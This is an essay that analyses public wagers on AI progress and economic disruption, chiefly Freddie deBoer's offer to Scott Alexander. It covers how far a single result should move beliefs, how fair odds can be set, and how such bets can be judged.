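Suppose all seventeen conditions hold, AGI arrives in 2030, and by 2033 AI is doing half of all office work. DeBoer would have been right about the three years the bet covers, but wrong about the larger question. Alexander's forecasts would look good, or if anything too slow, since his most likely scenario had automation reaching that point only in the late 2030s.

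Bryan Caplan once won a bet in much this way. He bet the commentator Mark Steyn $100 that no large country would officially leave the European Union before 2020. On 1 January 2020, the UK was still a member, and Caplan announced that he had won. The UK left on 31 January. Steyn agreed that Caplan was "quite right", and Caplan praised Steyn for not insisting that he was the real winner. The terms were clear enough to settle the bet, but hardly anyone would say that Caplan's forecast was a better guide than Steyn's to what happened to Britain.

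A win for deBoer would look more convincing if little had changed by 2040 either, but nobody will know that in February 2029.

### How far one result should move an onlooker

A calculation with invented beliefs gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that on deBoer's view of AI there is a 5% chance that AI breaks one of the limits by the deadline, and on his opponent's view a 25% chance. An onlooker starts out thinking the two views equally likely to be right. If every limit holds, the onlooker should raise the probability of deBoer's view to

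0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75) = 0.56, or 56%.

This is a small change, because both views made a win for deBoer likely. If AI does break a limit, the onlooker should move much further, to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.83, or 83%, for the opponent's view.

But deBoer can also lose by accident. Suppose there is a one in four chance, on either view, that a war or a shrinking occupation breaks a limit. The chance that deBoer loses for any reason is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375 on his opponent's view and 1 − 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.2875 on his own. An onlooker who heard only that he had lost should move to

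0.4375 / (0.4375 + 0.2875) = 0.60, or 60%.

Accidents would therefore make a loss nearly as uninformative as a win. Anyone who wants to learn from a loss will have to look at which conditions failed and why.

### Alexander's bet on pictures

Alexander has already been through a three-year bet about AI. In June 2022 he bet a commenter called Vitor $100, at even odds, that by June 2025 AI would master "compositionality" in images, which meant attaching the right properties to the right objects. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, then the best-known image generator, could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut.

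The terms were more concrete than deBoer's. They listed five prompts, one of which called for a library scene in stained glass, where a raven carrying a key perches on a woman's shoulder. The model would get ten tries at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it got every detail right in at least three of the five scenes. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any dispute.

They had a dispute within months. In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not produce pictures of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted three pictures as successes, which were a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a robot farmer with a red basketball. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge AI asked his staff to evaluate the pictures. The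 staff accepted only the cat. They thought the bell looked more like a globe, the ball was more orange than red, and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Forecasters misjudged this too. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, but Chen's team checked the newest models in January 2024 and accepted only two pictures out of five. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that a ChatGPT model got all five right in mid-2025. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that one ball counted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

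That settled the $100 bet. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that five prompts could show that AI had mastered compositionality. He called the argument a motte and bailey, a charge deBoer would also make the next year. After the 2024 check, the evaluators at Surge AI also questioned the bet, asking, "how well does it really measure image understanding?" Alexander himself tried a harder prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, and the model got it wrong.

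Still, the bet was worth making, because its result refuted a specific claim about what would be hard. Vitor had said that truly solving the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning that it would take something close to general intelligence, and a better image model then solved the version they had agreed on. People kept arguing much as before about whether AI "really understands" anything.

### Skeptics who lost and stayed skeptical

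In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu doubted a post that gave a better than 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, including high scores on several tests, a robot that could unload a dishwasher and a Tesla that almost never made a serious mistake. Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one milestone happened. They offered even odds for 2026, or a bet for 2030 in which their opponents would risk $3 to win $1.

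Readers complained, as Alexander's defenders could about deBoer's offer, that someone who thinks an outcome is 30% likely has no reason to take a bet that is worthwhile only if the outcome is more than 50% or 75% likely. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should think them much more likely than 30%. This was a decent answer, and two people took the bets. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either deadline.

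Without waiting for the milestones to be met, Barnett reviewed each one and concluded that he and Besiroglu had made "quite poor predictions". But he also wrote that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on a handful of benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy.

Caplan changed his mind about AI in a similarly limited way. ChatGPT got a D on his fall 2022 labor economics midterm, and he bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 got an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted with "no small dismay" that its mark would have been the fourth-highest in the class. He expected to lose that bet, and promptly made another with Barnett, this time against explosive growth.

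DeBoer was right to bet on the economy, because a skeptic can lose one bet after another about what AI can do and still reasonably doubt that it will transform the economy soon. But economic bets usually take much longer to settle.

### Bets on growth and jobs

The second bet between Caplan and Barnett is about whether world output will grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043. Several other people have made similar bets. In May 2025 the forecaster David Manheim bet Vasco Grilo, who considers AI a normal technology, that US unemployment would go above 8% in 2027. The table compares the open bets with deBoer's offer. The break-even column gives the chance of upheaval above which the first bettor should expect to profit.

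| Who bets on upheaval | Against | What has to happen | Stake and prize | Break-even | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, if he had accepted | deBoer | At least one of seventeen conditions fails in February 2029 | $5,000 to win $5,000 | 50% | Not agreed |
| Manheim | Grilo | US unemployment above 8% in 2027 | $1,000 to win $2,000 | 33% | Open |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | Moll and Ho | US GDP per person grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 to win $240,000 | 20% | Open |
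| Barnett | Caplan | World output grows 30% in a year before 2043 | $500 to win $2,000, paid at the value of S&P 500 shares | 20% | Open |
| Karnofsky | Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 to win $5,000 | 17% | Open |

DeBoer is the only one of these skeptics who asked for even odds. The others all agreed to pay out more than they could win, which is why they found opponents. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok said he didn't think either side of the bet between Moll and MacAskill was bullshitting, though he would side with Moll. At 4:1 odds, MacAskill presumably puts his chance of winning above 20% and Moll puts it below that. Alexander's refusal of even odds showed only that he probably put his own chance of winning below about 50%.

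The number of measures matters as well. It is easy to check whether unemployment has passed 8%, but Manheim took his side partly because he was pessimistic about US economic policy and expected a recession. If he wins, people will argue about whether AI contributed. A list like deBoer's covers more kinds of disruption, but every extra item is another way to lose by chance. Barnett and Besiroglu's rule reduces that risk, because they could not lose on one failed prediction. If deBoer had said that he would lose only when at least two conditions failed, one shrinking occupation could not have made him lose, while a real AI boom or collapse would probably still break several limits. He could also have paired conditions, so that high unemployment counted only if productivity had risen sharply too. That would exclude most wars and pandemics without anyone having to prove what caused the unemployment.

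Most of these bets also set a high bar. The economist Robert Gordon accepted a much lower one when he bet Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity growth would not average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. Growth had averaged 1.1% in the 2010s. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a business partner of Brynjolfsson's expects Brynjolfsson to win. If productivity grew by 2.5% a year, Brynjolfsson and deBoer could both win, and both would have a point, since AI could be helping the economy noticeably without disrupting it. Gordon's bet is a better test of whether AI is making any difference to growth, although a colleague of Brynjolfsson's thinks that the recent gains come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them.

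### Judges and deadlines

Karnofsky agreed to let Caplan, his opponent, judge their bet. Caplan will decide whether it is "plausible" that world output has quadrupled or halved, and he named three people to replace him if he dies or becomes incapacitated. They chose a human judge because official statistics might miss strange kinds of production, such as AI systems building things in outer space for their own purposes. Letting an opponent judge takes a lot of trust, and deBoer was complaining about Alexander's "weird swipes" only six months before his offer. He and Alexander would do better with a third person as judge.

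Moll and MacAskill relied on detailed rules instead. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* names the exact government data series. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. They specified that the population in "GDP per person" includes only humans, in case statisticians ever start counting AI systems. They put off choosing an arbiter, which could cause trouble, but an arbiter would have little to decide under these rules.

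Their bet also settles as soon as the economy meets the condition, so MacAskill could win in 2030 but Moll has to wait until early 2034. Long waits discourage people from betting. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to split their bet into a series of two-year contracts and to let people choose between two deadlines. DeBoer and Alexander could have agreed on separate bets for 2029, 2032 and 2036, each with its own limits and odds. The odds Alexander wanted for each date would have shown when he expected the upheaval, which is mostly what he and deBoer disagree about in the short run.

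### A version both sides could accept

The invented beliefs used earlier can also show what odds deBoer might have offered. In that example, he puts the chance of disruption at 5% and his opponent puts it at 25%. Suppose they have fixed the wording so that only real disruption counts, and the opponent risks $1,000 to win *W* dollars from deBoer.

The opponent expects to gain if

0.25 × *W* − 0.75 × 1,000 > 0, so *W* must be more than $3,000.

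DeBoer expects to gain if

0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × *W* > 0, so *W* must be less than $19,000.

Any prize between $3,000 and $19,000 therefore looks profitable to both of them. They can't both be right, but each can accept without acting against his beliefs. At about $5,667, each expects to gain $667. That prize implies a 15% chance of disruption, halfway between their beliefs.

DeBoer could have kept his stake at $5,000 and asked his opponent to stake $1,000. The opponent would then expect to gain 0.25 × 5,000 − 750 = $500, and deBoer would expect to gain 950 − 0.05 × 5,000 = $700. At the even odds deBoer actually offered, the same opponent would expect to lose $2,500.

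This assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins, which is doubtful if AI makes everybody rich. If the opponent thinks a dollar in a transformed economy will be worth only half as much to him as a dollar in a normal one, he needs a prize of more than $6,000. If he thinks it will be worth a tenth as much, he needs more than $30,000, and no prize will suit both men unless deBoer agrees that paying would hurt him less too.

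Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* deals with this by setting the stakes in S&P 500 shares bought in 2023, so Barnett's prize grows if AI drives up share prices. MacAskill and Karnofsky adjust their stakes for inflation, which protects the winner from rising prices, but the money could still be trivial to a winner who has become very rich. Neither method helps someone who expects AI to kill everyone, so Caplan paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance when they bet on the end of the world. Yudkowsky has to repay him with a profit if humanity still exists in 2030.

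### Was the offer worth making?

On the whole, the result would settle the disagreement. For three years deBoer had objected to a general mood about AI, and Alexander could answer that he didn't share the view deBoer was attacking. The list of conditions gave people something definite to disagree with. Within days, traders were pricing each condition separately, Kling had given a probability that deBoer would win, and zeshen had taken deBoer's side on sixteen of the seventeen conditions. They found the weak clause about occupations almost at once, before anybody had lost money on it. One of Kling's readers thought the bet was about 50–50, which is low for a bet that nothing much will happen.

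The offer was also useful even though the two men didn't bet, because it led Alexander to say that his median for AGI was in the early 2030s. That made it fairly clear that they might expect much the same economy in February 2029.

DeBoer deserves some patience over the details, because Barnett wrote that thinking up good concrete bets about AI timelines is "actually really damn hard", and Barnett's own list aged badly. The odds are harder to excuse, especially since deBoer treated Alexander's refusal of them as a retreat. If deBoer wins in 2029, he may be tempted to claim that the result shows much more than the small shift from 50% to 56% in the example above. Nobody has accepted the original terms, so he can still offer better ones.
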